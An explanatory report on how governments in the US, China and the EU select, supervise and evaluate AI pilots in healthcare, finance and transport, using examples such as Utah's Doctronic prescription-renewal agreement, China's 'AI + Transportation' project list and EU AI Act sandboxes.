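# Government AI Pilots in Medicine, Finance and Transport: How They Are Chosen, Supervised and Judged

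## What is a government AI pilot?

Governments in China, Europe and the United States allow artificial intelligence into hospitals, banks and road traffic in stages, and the first use on real cases is usually called a pilot. In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced one with Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient running out of a long-term medicine photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic's software checks the patient's identity and prescription record, asks about side effects and other drugs, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors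 review each one later. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent every month. The software may not start a new medicine or renew a controlled substance. The agreement runs for twelve months.

A pilot is the use of an AI system on real cases, limited in place, time or number of users, before a decision on wider use. Because the cases are real, a mistake can hurt someone. Without a pending decision on wider use, the same software used on the same scale would be a small product, not a pilot.

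### Neighbouring terms

A pilot list is a government's published list of the projects, sites or firms it has selected for early use of AI. Utah's online list gives each pilot's signing date, term, the legal relief granted and a link to the agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Chinese authorities publish lists of "application scenarios", meaning specific tasks in specific settings, such as reading chest scans in a hospital.

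A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator works with selected firms while they test a product under agreed limits. The idea entered European AI law with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act now requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Each firm and the authority agree on a "sandbox plan" that sets the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methodology. The law provides for tests in real-world conditions only "where appropriate", so a firm can go through a European sandbox without a pilot. Some sandboxes elsewhere offer legal guidance without testing any product.

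Live testing means testing with real customers, patients or traffic rather than stored or synthetic data. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a programme called AI Live Testing. European law uses the term "testing in real-world conditions" and calls for a plan that states where the test happens, on whom, for how long and with what monitoring. A recent amendment to the EU AI Act also provides for national frameworks for testing products, including vehicles, that are covered by separate EU product laws.

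"AI application pilot base" is the term most likely to mislead an English reader. It refers to a Chinese state-backed facility that tests AI products for one industry between the laboratory and full deployment. "Pilot" here translates *zhongshi*, literally an intermediate test, which China Electronics News' *Building Modern Pilot-Testing Capacity* (2024) explains as the transitional test that takes a new product from trial manufacture into production. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, described the bases as shared platforms for spreading and standardising AI applications and, according to China Securities Journal's *Increasing Financial and Fiscal Support for AI* (2025), named manufacturing, medicine, transport, finance and energy as priority fields. By December 2026 there were more than 30 national bases, according to Xinhua's *China's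 AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One in Nanjing serves the steel industry, and The Standard's *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry* lists its tasks as building datasets, industry-specific models and testing platforms. Much of that work can happen before any customer or patient encounters the product, so a pilot base may operate for months without running a pilot in the sense used here.

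### Who selects, who tests, who sees the results

Readers can better judge how much a pilot can prove by asking who selected the project, who runs the tests and who sees the results than by relying on its official name.

In Utah the AI office cannot select a project alone. The agency that regulates the profession, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps from first conversation to signature, including a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, a review by outside clinical and technical experts, and a demonstration version that officials can try to break. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on the licensing of the state's doctors, complained in an April 2026 letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Early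 consultation matters because a board that deals with doctors' professional standards is likely to worry about different failures than an office with a mandate to foster innovation, and before the agreement is signed its concerns can still be written into the conditions. The board has since formed a working group on AI, and the Utah office now takes new clinical proposals to it.

Doctronic does most of the testing itself. Its own physicians judge whether the software decided correctly, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's AI office has started an independent review. The physicians' judgement carries some weight because they are licensed and have professional reputations to protect, but they work for the company whose product they are assessing. Utah has partly acknowledged this conflict of interest. Its AI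 office audits key figures and plans to send future proposals to third-party evaluators it chooses.

The office receives data on the results every month, and the public gets a shorter account every quarter. At a minimum, the public account must include the pilot's current phase, the dates and scores that led to each change of phase, a general description of the disputed cases, and how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with one another. Under the Doctronic agreement, the office receives excerpts from a random sample of cases, with identifying details removed. The public version need not contain these excerpts. In the European Union, the authority writes an exit report for each firm that leaves a sandbox, and the firm can use it as evidence that its product complies with the law.

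### Four arrangements behind one phrase

"Government-run" covers four quite different arrangements, and the difference lies mainly in who uses the AI and who answers for it.

The state may deploy the AI itself, which makes the same government the customer, user and judge. Japan's Digital Agency is testing a system named Gennai with about 180,000 civil servants across all ministries from May 2026 to March 2027, according to AiSeek's *Government AI 'Gennai' launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). The trial is limited far more in time than in size, and the agency has already scheduled full use for fiscal 2027, based on the trial's results. On a smaller scale, Shenzhen's social security bureau is asking for software that reads medical bills from work injuries and picks out treatments unrelated to the injury, according to the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information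 Technology's *"City + AI" Application Scenario List (Fifth Batch)*.

A government may instead fund a public service to use AI. A health ministry might pay hospitals to try software that reads scans. The hospitals would run the software and remain responsible for their patients, and the ministry would influence the pilot through the conditions it attached to the money. A looser example is the *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022), which the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology issued with five other ministries. It directs local governments to supply computing power, data, talent and capital for new uses of AI, in manufacturing as well as in services.

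In other pilots, a regulator supervises a test that the firm runs, as Britain's medicines and devices regulator does in the programme described in MHRA's *AI Airlock*. This arrangement suits finance. Nassr and Mueller's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (2026) points out that financial rules in most rich countries apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank that wants to try an AI model may therefore not need an exemption. It is more likely to be unsure how a supervisor will interpret the existing rules, for instance what counts as a fair enough result or adequate human control.

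The Utah pilot is a limited permit. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah waived its requirements. The state neither buys nor operates the software. It sets a rule aside for one company, one product and one group of tasks, and anyone harmed can still sue the company. Utah calls its programme a sandbox and supervises the firms in it, so in practice the permit is hard to tell apart from a supervised test. One workable way to distinguish them is to ask whether the activity would be unlawful if the regulator withdrew.

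### Benchmarks, trials and licences

A pilot is one of several ways to learn about an AI system or to control it, and officials do not always distinguish between them. In the application form in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks firms for evidence that their product will work. Its examples are academic literature, testing before deployment, experience with similar products and clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines and medical devices. A firm can bring such evidence to a pilot, but none of it replaces the pilot.

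A laboratory benchmark tests a system on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Only a benchmark can test ten systems on the same cases in an afternoon, or gather a thousand examples of a rare disease that a clinic would need decades to see. But it leaves out everything around the system, such as the blurred photograph of a pill bottle, the patient who forgets to mention a drug, or the pharmacist who refuses the order.

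A randomised trial randomly assigns patients, drivers or customers to a group with the AI or a group without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than luck would produce was caused by the AI. Most pilots have no comparison group. Utah asks firms for a year-end report of benefits such as better adherence to medication and fewer emergency visits. But people who sign up for a prescription app may well already be more organised about their medicines, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the software.

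A product licence is a legal decision about who may sell what, and for which purpose. In the European Union, a high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the AI Act's requirements, and it carries the CE marking to show that it does. A pilot permit gives much less. The Doctronic agreement states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state, and the office can end it at any time, for any reason. A state permit also cannot replace a federal one. In October 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quoted the law professor Sara Gerke on a newer Utah pilot, in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams. She said Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, which leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

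Unlike the others, a pilot can show whether the whole arrangement works in ordinary use, including whether patients get through the identity check, how often the software hands a case to a human, and whether pharmacies accept the prescriptions they receive. It can also show a government which of its rules need changing, which the Utah office gives as the main reason for its agreements.

### Reliability and safety

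Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. Safety is how far its use avoids harm, including harm from correct outputs that people misuse or misread. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Definitions*, a page of the Act's terms from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers predictable human behaviour that departs from the intended purpose.

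Software can become more reliable while the harm to patients increases. Suppose that software for renewing prescriptions makes 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and the doctor who checks them reads carefully and catches 18, so two reach patients. The company then improves the software until it makes only 10 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. But after months of sound recommendations, the doctor has stopped reading closely and catches only one, so nine reach patients, more than four times as many as before.

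The usual measurements can hide this. Utah's benchmarks include the rate at which reviewing doctors agree with the AI. In the example that rate rises from 98.2 to 99.9 percent, because every approval counts as agreement, even from a doctor who approves everything. Utah also wants the public reports to compare this rate with how often doctors disagree among themselves, which offers some protection. If two doctors working separately differ on one renewal in twenty, and the reviewer differs from the software on one in a thousand, someone should check whether the reviewer is still reading the cases. Finance has the same problem. Nassr and Mueller note that many find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop", a person who must check or approve what the AI does, should work in practice.

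### From stored data to independent use

A cautious sequence of testing has four stages, and each exposes the system to something that the one before kept out.

Testing begins with stored data. Developers run the system on past cases and compare its answers with what happened or with what experts decided. This puts nobody at risk and is easy to repeat, but how much it shows depends on how closely the old cases resemble the new job. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Those figures come from diagnosing new complaints, while the pilot covers renewals of medicines that patients already take, where the dangers are a missed interaction or an overdue blood test.

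In silent running, the system receives live cases and the tester records its output, but nobody uses that output. For example, a bank could let a new model score loan applications while still using the old one to make decisions. This stage is useful because the human decides without seeing the machine's answer, so the machine can't have influenced the human when their answers match. It doesn't show how people behave once they see the answer. The Doctronic agreement skips this stage and goes directly to supervised use.

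In supervised use, the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. Overreliance can first appear at this stage, and the government has to decide how much evidence is enough to move to the next one. Utah at first required 250 prescriptions in total before Doctronic was eligible for the next phase, so 250 renewals of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure pill, could have led to unsupervised renewals of apixaban, a blood thinner. The Utah office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and must itself approve the move.

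In limited independent use, the system acts without prior approval within a fixed set of tasks, and people check its work afterwards. Nolla Health's acne pilot follows the same path as Doctronic's, with smaller numbers. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the software has issued them, and later reviews a weekly sample. Checking afterwards makes sense when there is time to correct a mistake, as there often is with a cream or a 90-day refill. It is much less useful for a mistake that causes immediate harm, such as a car failing to brake. As a general rule for its clinical pilots, Utah's office is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would cause more serious harm or harm that is harder to undo.

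## How do governments choose sectors and projects for pilot lists?

Hospitals, banks and roads appear on pilot lists in countries that otherwise regulate AI quite differently, for practical reasons. Each sector already has regulators that license people or products. A government that wants to try AI there can relax an existing condition or add a new one, as Utah did for prescriptions, and it has inspectors and penalties ready if the trial goes badly. Each sector also keeps good records. Hospitals store old scans with the diagnoses that followed, banks record which borrowers repaid, and police write up crashes. Developers can train systems on these records, and evaluators can check the systems' answers against them.

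Outcomes in these sectors are also measurable, though some take much longer than others. A biopsy can show within weeks whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. A borrower may take three years to default, so a twelve-month pilot of a lending model will mostly measure shorter-term results, such as how often it agrees with the bank's existing model. Errors such as a wrong dose or a missed pedestrian are also harmful enough to justify a supervised trial first, unlike a bad film recommendation.

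### The reasons officials give

An outsider would give those reasons, but officials tend to give different ones. Li Yang, China's vice minister of transport, called transport a pioneering field for AI because it has varied and complex scenarios, rich data and high demand for applications, according to a press conference report carried by Webull, a brokerage. Data is the only reason the two accounts share.

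In 2022 the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and five other ministries issued a policy on scenario lists that emphasized growth even more. They asked local governments, leading companies and industry associations to collect and publish AI scenarios regularly, so that support for young AI firms would shift from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities". Such a list is close to a catalogue of potential customers. Days later the science ministry announced its first ten "demonstration" scenarios, and Xinhua reported that the aim was to help steady the economy and cultivate new sources of growth. The ten covered self-driving, medical diagnosis, farms, ports, mines, factories, homes, schools, courts and supply chains, but not finance.

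Officials sometimes treat danger as a reason to use AI sooner. Xinhua reported that Wang Ruomeng of China's planning agency said projects in the years to 2030 would give priority to mining, work at heights and disaster response. Presumably this is because machines can do work that might kill a person. In the same article, the economist Zhu Keli expected mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because their problems are clear and the gains are easy to quantify. He wanted health care to adopt it steadily rather than rush to follow the trend.

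Most likely, demand and industrial policy put a sector on the pilot list, while its regulators and the potential for harm shape what happens there afterwards. Governments can also weigh harm when selecting pilots. Utah's AI office does this, but it chooses among individual proposals for clinics and has no national industry to build.

### From pilot zones to AI agents

China has been selecting places and projects for AI trials since at least 2019. Its lists first covered cities, then tasks, then individual projects. In August 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology invited cities to apply to become AI pilot zones, aiming for about 20 by 2023. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) set the entry conditions. In principle a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, about $700 million at the time,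 and related industries worth more than 20 billion yuan. It also needed research institutes, data centres and a dedicated AI fund. The city wrote a plan, the province reviewed it, and the ministry convened experts from universities, research institutes and companies to assess it.

The ministry named fifteen fields for demonstrations in the zones, including medical care, finance, transport, commerce and housekeeping services. It also gave each city a specialism, which was mostly something the city was already good at. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the strengths of the first eleven zones, and none has medicine or finance as its strength. Hefei had speech technology and robotics. Jinan had applications in manufacturing, agriculture and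 transport, and Deqing, a county near Hangzhou, had self-driving, smart agriculture and county government.

Choosing strong cities made early success more likely but the results harder to apply elsewhere. Software that reads scans well in a hospital with new scanners and the developer's engineers nearby may do worse in a county hospital that has neither. The ministry addressed this slightly by letting some counties apply, but only those with obvious advantages in the AI industry.

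In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative that covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes press answers in which an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summarised the initiative's targets. By 2027 AI should be broadly and deeply integrated with key sectors, and the adoption rate of new smart devices, agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent. Under such a target officials can still reject a product, but they have much less room to conclude from a pilot that a whole kind of application should wait until 2030.

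On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry followed with opinions setting out 19 scenarios for AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out actions, such as making a payment, as well as produce text. In finance the agencies want agents for risk control, including credit approval, transaction monitoring, fraud interception and money-laundering checks. In transport they want agents to supervise safety, direct emergency responses and manage traffic, but the scenario does not include driving. In medicine they are more cautious about agents that deal with patients than about those that help doctors. They call for better performance in image analysis, diagnostic reasoning and treatment plans, but want agents that question patients before an appointment or explain test results to them to develop "gradually".

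The same opinions contain the clearest Chinese rule linking scenarios to risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They can then require a developer to file details of its agent with the authorities, put it through tests, and recall it if it proves faulty. For entertainment and office work, the three agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting and supervision by the platforms that distribute agents.

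The agencies did not define "sensitive", set a pass mark for any test or say what would trigger a recall. Geopolitechs makes a reasonable guess that the stricter treatment will cover finance, health care, transport, government services, courts, energy and public security. The agencies named health care, transport, media and public security as fields for mandatory standards, but not finance. Until the sector regulators write their rules, a hospital that wants to try a diagnostic agent will not know what evidence approval depends on.

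State-backed pilot bases are a step between these policies and actual use. By June 2026 there were national bases in finance, health care and electricity, according to Reuters, and in December the planning agency named transport, health care, manufacturing and energy among the fields where it would keep promoting them. Xinhua described their work as opening up scenarios, validating solutions and turning the results into standards, which lowers the cost of adopting AI. A company may run a base. In Jinan, Inspur Yunzhou, which operates an industrial internet platform, is building one for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration scenarios there. This brings in people who know the software, but it also lets a firm with a commercial interest in the market help decide what counts as validated.

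### The 354 transport projects

In June 2026 the Ministry of Transport and four other departments published an action plan in which they promised more than 100 pilot projects and more than 1,000 participating organisations, according to TMTPost, a technology news site. The ministry then described 41 priority scenarios in ten groups and invited applications. Xu Wenqiang, the head of its science and technology department, said in remarks published by Yicai that it received more than 1,000 applications within a few months. The ministry selected 354 projects across 30 provincial-level regions for its first "AI + Transportation" list, more than three times the plan's minimum. People's Daily reported the list in mid-November.

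Experts convened by the ministry reviewed the applications and gave priority to technological innovation, integration with the operator's business, practical results, and value for demonstration and promotion, according to Anhuinews' *First List of Typical "AI + Transportation" Application Scenarios Released* (2026). Safety is not one of these four criteria, though it could count under practical results, since a system that kept causing accidents would score badly. But most projects will have run only briefly or in few places before selection, so their applications will contain plenty of figures on hours saved and hardly any on failures that happen once in a million trips.

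Safety also features prominently on the list as something AI is supposed to deliver. In its guide to the 41 scenarios, the Ministry of Transport put eight under "intelligent safety supervision", including landslide warnings, rescue at sea and the monitoring of metro lines, although one of the eight is auditing accounts. Another scenario, in the driving group, is testing self-driving systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, with AI generating the rare and extreme situations. Projects of that kind could produce the evidence that the selection criteria do not require.

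A project meant to improve safety still needs to be checked for errors. Hefei Metro's entry on the list includes seven robot pilots and one platform that directs the robots, for passenger services, tunnel inspection and train maintenance. Anhuinews reported that the robots had made night-time tunnel patrols and train inspections much more efficient. But if a robot covered a tunnel in half the time and missed one in fifty of the cracks a worker would have found, the tunnel would be less safe despite the faster patrol. An evaluator would learn this only by sending people to inspect some of the same stretches independently.

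The ministry could reasonably use the list to find promising projects and leave safety to other procedures, because a place on the list is not a permit. A listed self-driving truck still needs the separate permits that China requires for automated driving on public roads, and a metro operator still has to follow railway safety rules. This argument is weaker for software that may need no permit of its own, such as a model that ranks maintenance alarms or plans inspection routes. Mistakes by such software can still matter a great deal.

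The composition of the list also suggests that testing is not its main purpose. The newswire Cailian Press counted 253 projects for promoting applications, 69 for demonstrating innovations and 42 for technical breakthroughs. These figures add up to 364, so either one of them is wrong or some projects are counted twice, but either way about seven in ten projects are meant to spread an application. Xu has described the strategy as promoting mature technology at scale, demonstrating combinations of technologies and concentrating research on core problems, according to Economic Information Daily's *Construction Starts on First 41 Typical Scenarios* (2026). The ministry has largely made the decision on wider use of technology it already regards as mature, so projects that promote such technology are pilots only in a loose sense. So are the driverless delivery vehicles that a postal official described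 in the same article as a pilot application, since more than 16,000 of them were on the road.

Transport companies lead 263 of the projects on the list, nearly three quarters. This favours honest results, because a port or bus company that has to use a system has more reason to notice its faults than the firm that sold it. Xiao Qinglan (2026), in *First "AI + Transportation" Scenario List Released*, reported that the ministry will cultivate benchmark projects, put excellent results into a library and help other regions reuse them. The library has no place for failed projects, though a bus company in another province would learn at least as much from one.

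### Shanghai's route from pilot to demonstration

Shanghai's older scheme had a fixed end date and a review. On 14 December 2020 the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization named nine organisations as its third batch of AI pilot scenarios. It had invited proposals, visited the sites, matched firms that had the technology to organisations that had a task for it, and asked experts to review the result. The airport group would use AI to manage traffic outside the terminals. The Shanghai branch of ICBC, a state-owned bank, would build a "smart bank", and a company in the car-making district would run driverless vehicles on a larger scale. The list also included a park and two shopping projects.

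The trial period ran to December 2021, after which the commission would evaluate the projects and give the best "demonstration" status. During the trial, each organisation had to secure funding, assemble a team of experts and protect personal privacy and information security. It also had to present interim results at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and the city's Smart City Experience Week. The commission asked district governments to develop models that others could copy and to promote them across the city. Publicity therefore began about a year before the evaluation. An airport that had presented its system at an international conference would find it hard to report in December that the system didn't work.

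In a second notice of the same date, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization promoted four of the first batch of pilots: a school group, the Shanghai Tenth People's Hospital, a technology park and a neighbourhood. It described the review for promotion in almost the same terms as the review for entry, with site visits, matching of supply and demand, and expert assessment. The four now had to publicise their results, help to write standards and keep bringing in more advanced AI, so other hospitals that came to see the system might find a different one from the one the experts had assessed.

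The commission published no results for any of the four. It may well have had them, but another hospital deciding whether to follow the Tenth People's Hospital would have seen only the award. Choosing the best projects is also different from setting a standard. If five pilots of tumour-detection software miss 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 percent of tumours, a committee that has to pick a winner will promote the one that misses 8 percent. If the committee had instead set a limit of 5 percent in advance, it would promote none of them, and the city would know that the software isn't ready.

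By 2025 Shanghai had made its selection more formal. The city's economic and transport authorities had a third party, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, review applications for a list of AI scenarios in transport. The association's staff checked whether each application was complete and truthful, and a panel of AI and transport specialists then questioned the applicants in person, according to the Shanghai Municipal Transportation Commission. The panel assessed each project's feasibility, how advanced its technology was, whether its benefits would last and how capable the team was. Of the 51 applications, 18 succeeded, according to the commission's *Notice on the Projects Selected as AI Demonstration Scenarios in Shanghai Transport* (2025).

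The face-to-face questioning is an improvement, because specialists can ask about failures that an application leaves out. But an industry association is an odd choice of reviewer, since its purpose is to advance the industry whose products it reviews. In its call for applications, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization did ask for systems to stop buses from hitting other vehicles or plunging into rivers. As with the national list, though, the authorities left safety for applicants to offer and looked for innovation, good results and ease of copying.

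### Lists from above and lists filled by applicants

Some lists name no projects. China's National Health Commission drew up a catalogue of uses for AI in health care that runs from diagnosis and prescription checks to robots that search collapsed buildings for survivors. Each entry has a short definition and a paragraph on what the technology could do. For reading scans, the commission mentions faster work, earlier detection and lower staff costs. Software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy and software that finds patients a parking space are described in the same format, and neither entry sets a required accuracy. Guangdong province published a similar list in April 2025 after surveying demand in manufacturing, education, medicine and safety. Ten of its 30 categories were in manufacturing.

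Officials who write such a list can include tasks that no company would propose. The health commission's catalogue includes a system that finds children who have missed a vaccination and reminds their parents, which is useful but unlikely to be very profitable. But nobody has to supply evidence to get a task onto the list. A hospital manager who sees "intelligent diagnosis" in an official catalogue may take it as a sign that such products work, although the commission has said only that it would like hospitals to use them.

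Some governments choose from applications, in which a firm or hospital proposes a particular product and answers questions about it. Utah's AI office and Britain's AI Airlock for medical devices work this way, and Hong Kong's banking regulator selects from use cases that banks propose. The regulator can refuse a product or admit it on conditions, and outsiders can later ask what became of it. But officials see only what applicants bring, and the applicants are rarely typical. A long written proposal, such as Utah requires, is much harder for a rural clinic to produce than for a company with lawyers.

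The transport ministry combined the two methods by writing 41 scenarios itself and then letting organisations apply. The resulting list still reflects which provinces were ready. Xu said in the Yicai report that Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, prosperous provinces on the east coast, led because of their industry and digital infrastructure. Central and western provinces applied with projects in road maintenance, river shipping and long-distance haulage. Their applications make the list more varied than the pilot zones were, since a mountain road in the west will test a monitoring system in ways that a new motorway in Jiangsu does not.

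### Do the lists test AI or promote it?

Critics can point first to the pilot zones' stated purpose, which according to CSET was to encourage the AI industry to expand in cities where it was already well established. The zones received money and favourable local rules, and in exchange they were to find applications with practical benefits. CSET compared the zones on research talent, computing power, data and industrial base, because the ministry had cited those strengths. These measures can show whether a city is a good place to found an AI company, but they don't measure how often the software in its hospitals is wrong.

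In its 2019 guidelines, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology asked zones to run long-term "social experiments" to record how AI changed the behaviour of individuals and organisations, the structure of employment and people's incomes. This was ambitious, because few pilots anywhere last long enough to attempt it. But these are effects of AI spreading through a city, and a zone could document them thoroughly without recording any misdiagnoses. A rise in local incomes would not show that a diagnostic system was safe.

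Later lists set more concrete targets, mainly for volume. In a 2024 list of self-driving pilots, the Ministry of Transport gave the city of Ordos the task of running 30 self-driving heavy trucks on coal routes for at least 3 million kilometres and moving at least 800,000 tonnes. A distance target is useful because rare failures show up only after a lot of driving, but it doesn't show whether human drivers had to take over every hour or once a year. Railway alarm counts have a similar limitation. Economic Information Daily reported that cameras and radar along high-speed lines had led to nearly 310,000 valid alarms about people or objects on the track by April 2026. Judging the system also requires knowing how many alarms were false and how many intruders it missed.

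Officials sometimes measure safety. The Ministry of Transport's published list of lessons from earlier pilots includes a motorway in Hebei province where the authorities control traffic lane by lane. They reported a 90 percent fall in secondary accidents, which are crashes caused by an earlier one. Pilots should report this kind of outcome, but the ministry did not give the number of crashes, and a fall from ten to one could be largely due to chance. It also did not compare the road with a similar one without the system. The list was meant to collect successful experience, so it would leave out pilots that made no difference.

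The official reply is that development and safety belong together. An official from the internet regulator, answering questions about the 2026 opinions, named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents. The official called safety and reliability baseline requirements, and said the new framework should leave agents both free to develop and well regulated. This position builds on an older one. In 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology wanted large-scale use to drive the improvement of AI systems. On that view, promoting a system also helps test it, because systems are tested through wide use.

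This argument has some merit, because no laboratory can reproduce everything that happens in a metro tunnel, and engineers do improve software by watching it fail. It holds best where failures do little harm and are visible and recorded, as when a sorting machine sends a parcel to the wrong depot. It is much weaker when software that reads scans misses a tumour, because the patient goes home reassured and the hospital may not find out for two years, during which the miss is counted as a correct answer. To learn from these errors, someone would have to follow up the patients the software had cleared, and a target for the number of hospitals using it gives nobody a reason to pay for that.

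Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts consider the more alarming scenarios about agents overstated, since people can always impose hard limits through spending caps, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. In finance, such limits address some of the risk. A bank that caps an agent's payments at 500 yuan each can lose no more than that on any one payment. Medicine has no equivalent cap, because a single misread scan can kill a patient, and restricting the software's permissions would not stop it from misreading the scan.

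The tiered rule in the 2026 opinions reflects this difference in principle, since it reserves official testing and recall for the sectors where mistakes do the most damage. The agencies also called for third-party evaluation of agents and for published reports on how mature the technology and its applications are. If those reports include the agents that failed, with error rates and the number of cases, they would give hospitals and banks information the lists have so far lacked. The officials compiling these reports will be working under the 70 percent adoption target for 2027.

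## What permissions and safeguards come with a pilot?

A hospital or bank on a pilot list still needs a legal basis for using the AI, and there are three common ones. A regulator can waive a rule that forbids the use, as Utah did for prescription renewals. It can issue a permit with conditions, as many governments do for self-driving cars. Or it can supervise a use that is already lawful, such as a bank's new fraud-detection model. "Sandbox" can refer to any of these. Cullen International (2024), a research firm that tracks regulation, found that European sandboxes typically offer differing degrees of relief from the rules.

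Under a waiver, a permit or supervised use, a person injured by the product can usually still sue, but the legal basis affects how easy the case is to win. A waiver stops the regulator from punishing a breach of the waived rule. It can also weaken the injured person's case, because a court can no longer treat the breach as evidence of carelessness and has to work out what a careful company would have done. A permit tends to help the injured person. If it requires a safety driver and the company sent the car out without one, that breach is evidence against the company. Supervised use does not change who is liable. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account is responsible, as it would be with any other software, and the regulator that watched the test is not normally liable. A doctor or hospital that relied on the system may be liable alongside its maker, depending on national law.

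### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines three approaches: its sandboxes mostly provide supervision, tests on real people outside the sandboxes need something close to a permit, and authorities can waive a few conditions.

The European Commission's *Article 58* requires an authority to answer a company's application to a sandbox within three months and gives small firms free access, apart from exceptional costs. Once the authority and the company agree on a plan, the authority advises the company on what the law requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend the test temporarily or permanently if nobody can find an effective way to reduce a serious risk.

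Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the bodies that certify and police products must take the authority's exit report "positively into account" to speed up certification. The public can see the report only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose test went badly has little reason to agree. Authorities must also publish annual reports, or extracts from them, which are supposed to cover incidents and lessons learned. For many failed tests, outsiders may see only such an extract.

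A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. For other laws, it gets this protection only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. A lender testing a credit model would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the start. The company remains liable for any damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this liability could deter developers from joining. It could, but without liability the injured person or the taxpayer would pay for an injury.

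For now, the protection from fines matters less than it appears to, because most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the advice and the exit report are probably the better reasons to join.

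A sandbox can also give developers access to data. According to *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, a company may process personal data for a project in the public interest if it needs the data, keeps them secure, does not share them with outsiders and deletes them afterwards. This could help a developer train software on records that a hospital collected for treatment.

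### Testing on real people in Europe

To test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox, a company must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may start the test, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a test without reading the plan.

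Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* sets out the other conditions. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people with the power to intervene must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The authority can inspect without warning. The company must report any serious incident, and must either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system quickly.

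People must consent before they take part. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 61* lists what the company has to tell them, including the test's purpose and length, whom to contact and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but not the system's known error rate, which a patient would presumably want to know first.

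According to Mishcon de Reya, the authority may set aside two of these conditions inside a sandbox: the six-month limit and the specific duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Extra time makes sense for a slow disease or a long loan, but it is harder to see why a supervised test should protect children or disabled people less. The authority and the company must still agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, so these people keep some protection, but more of it depends on negotiation.

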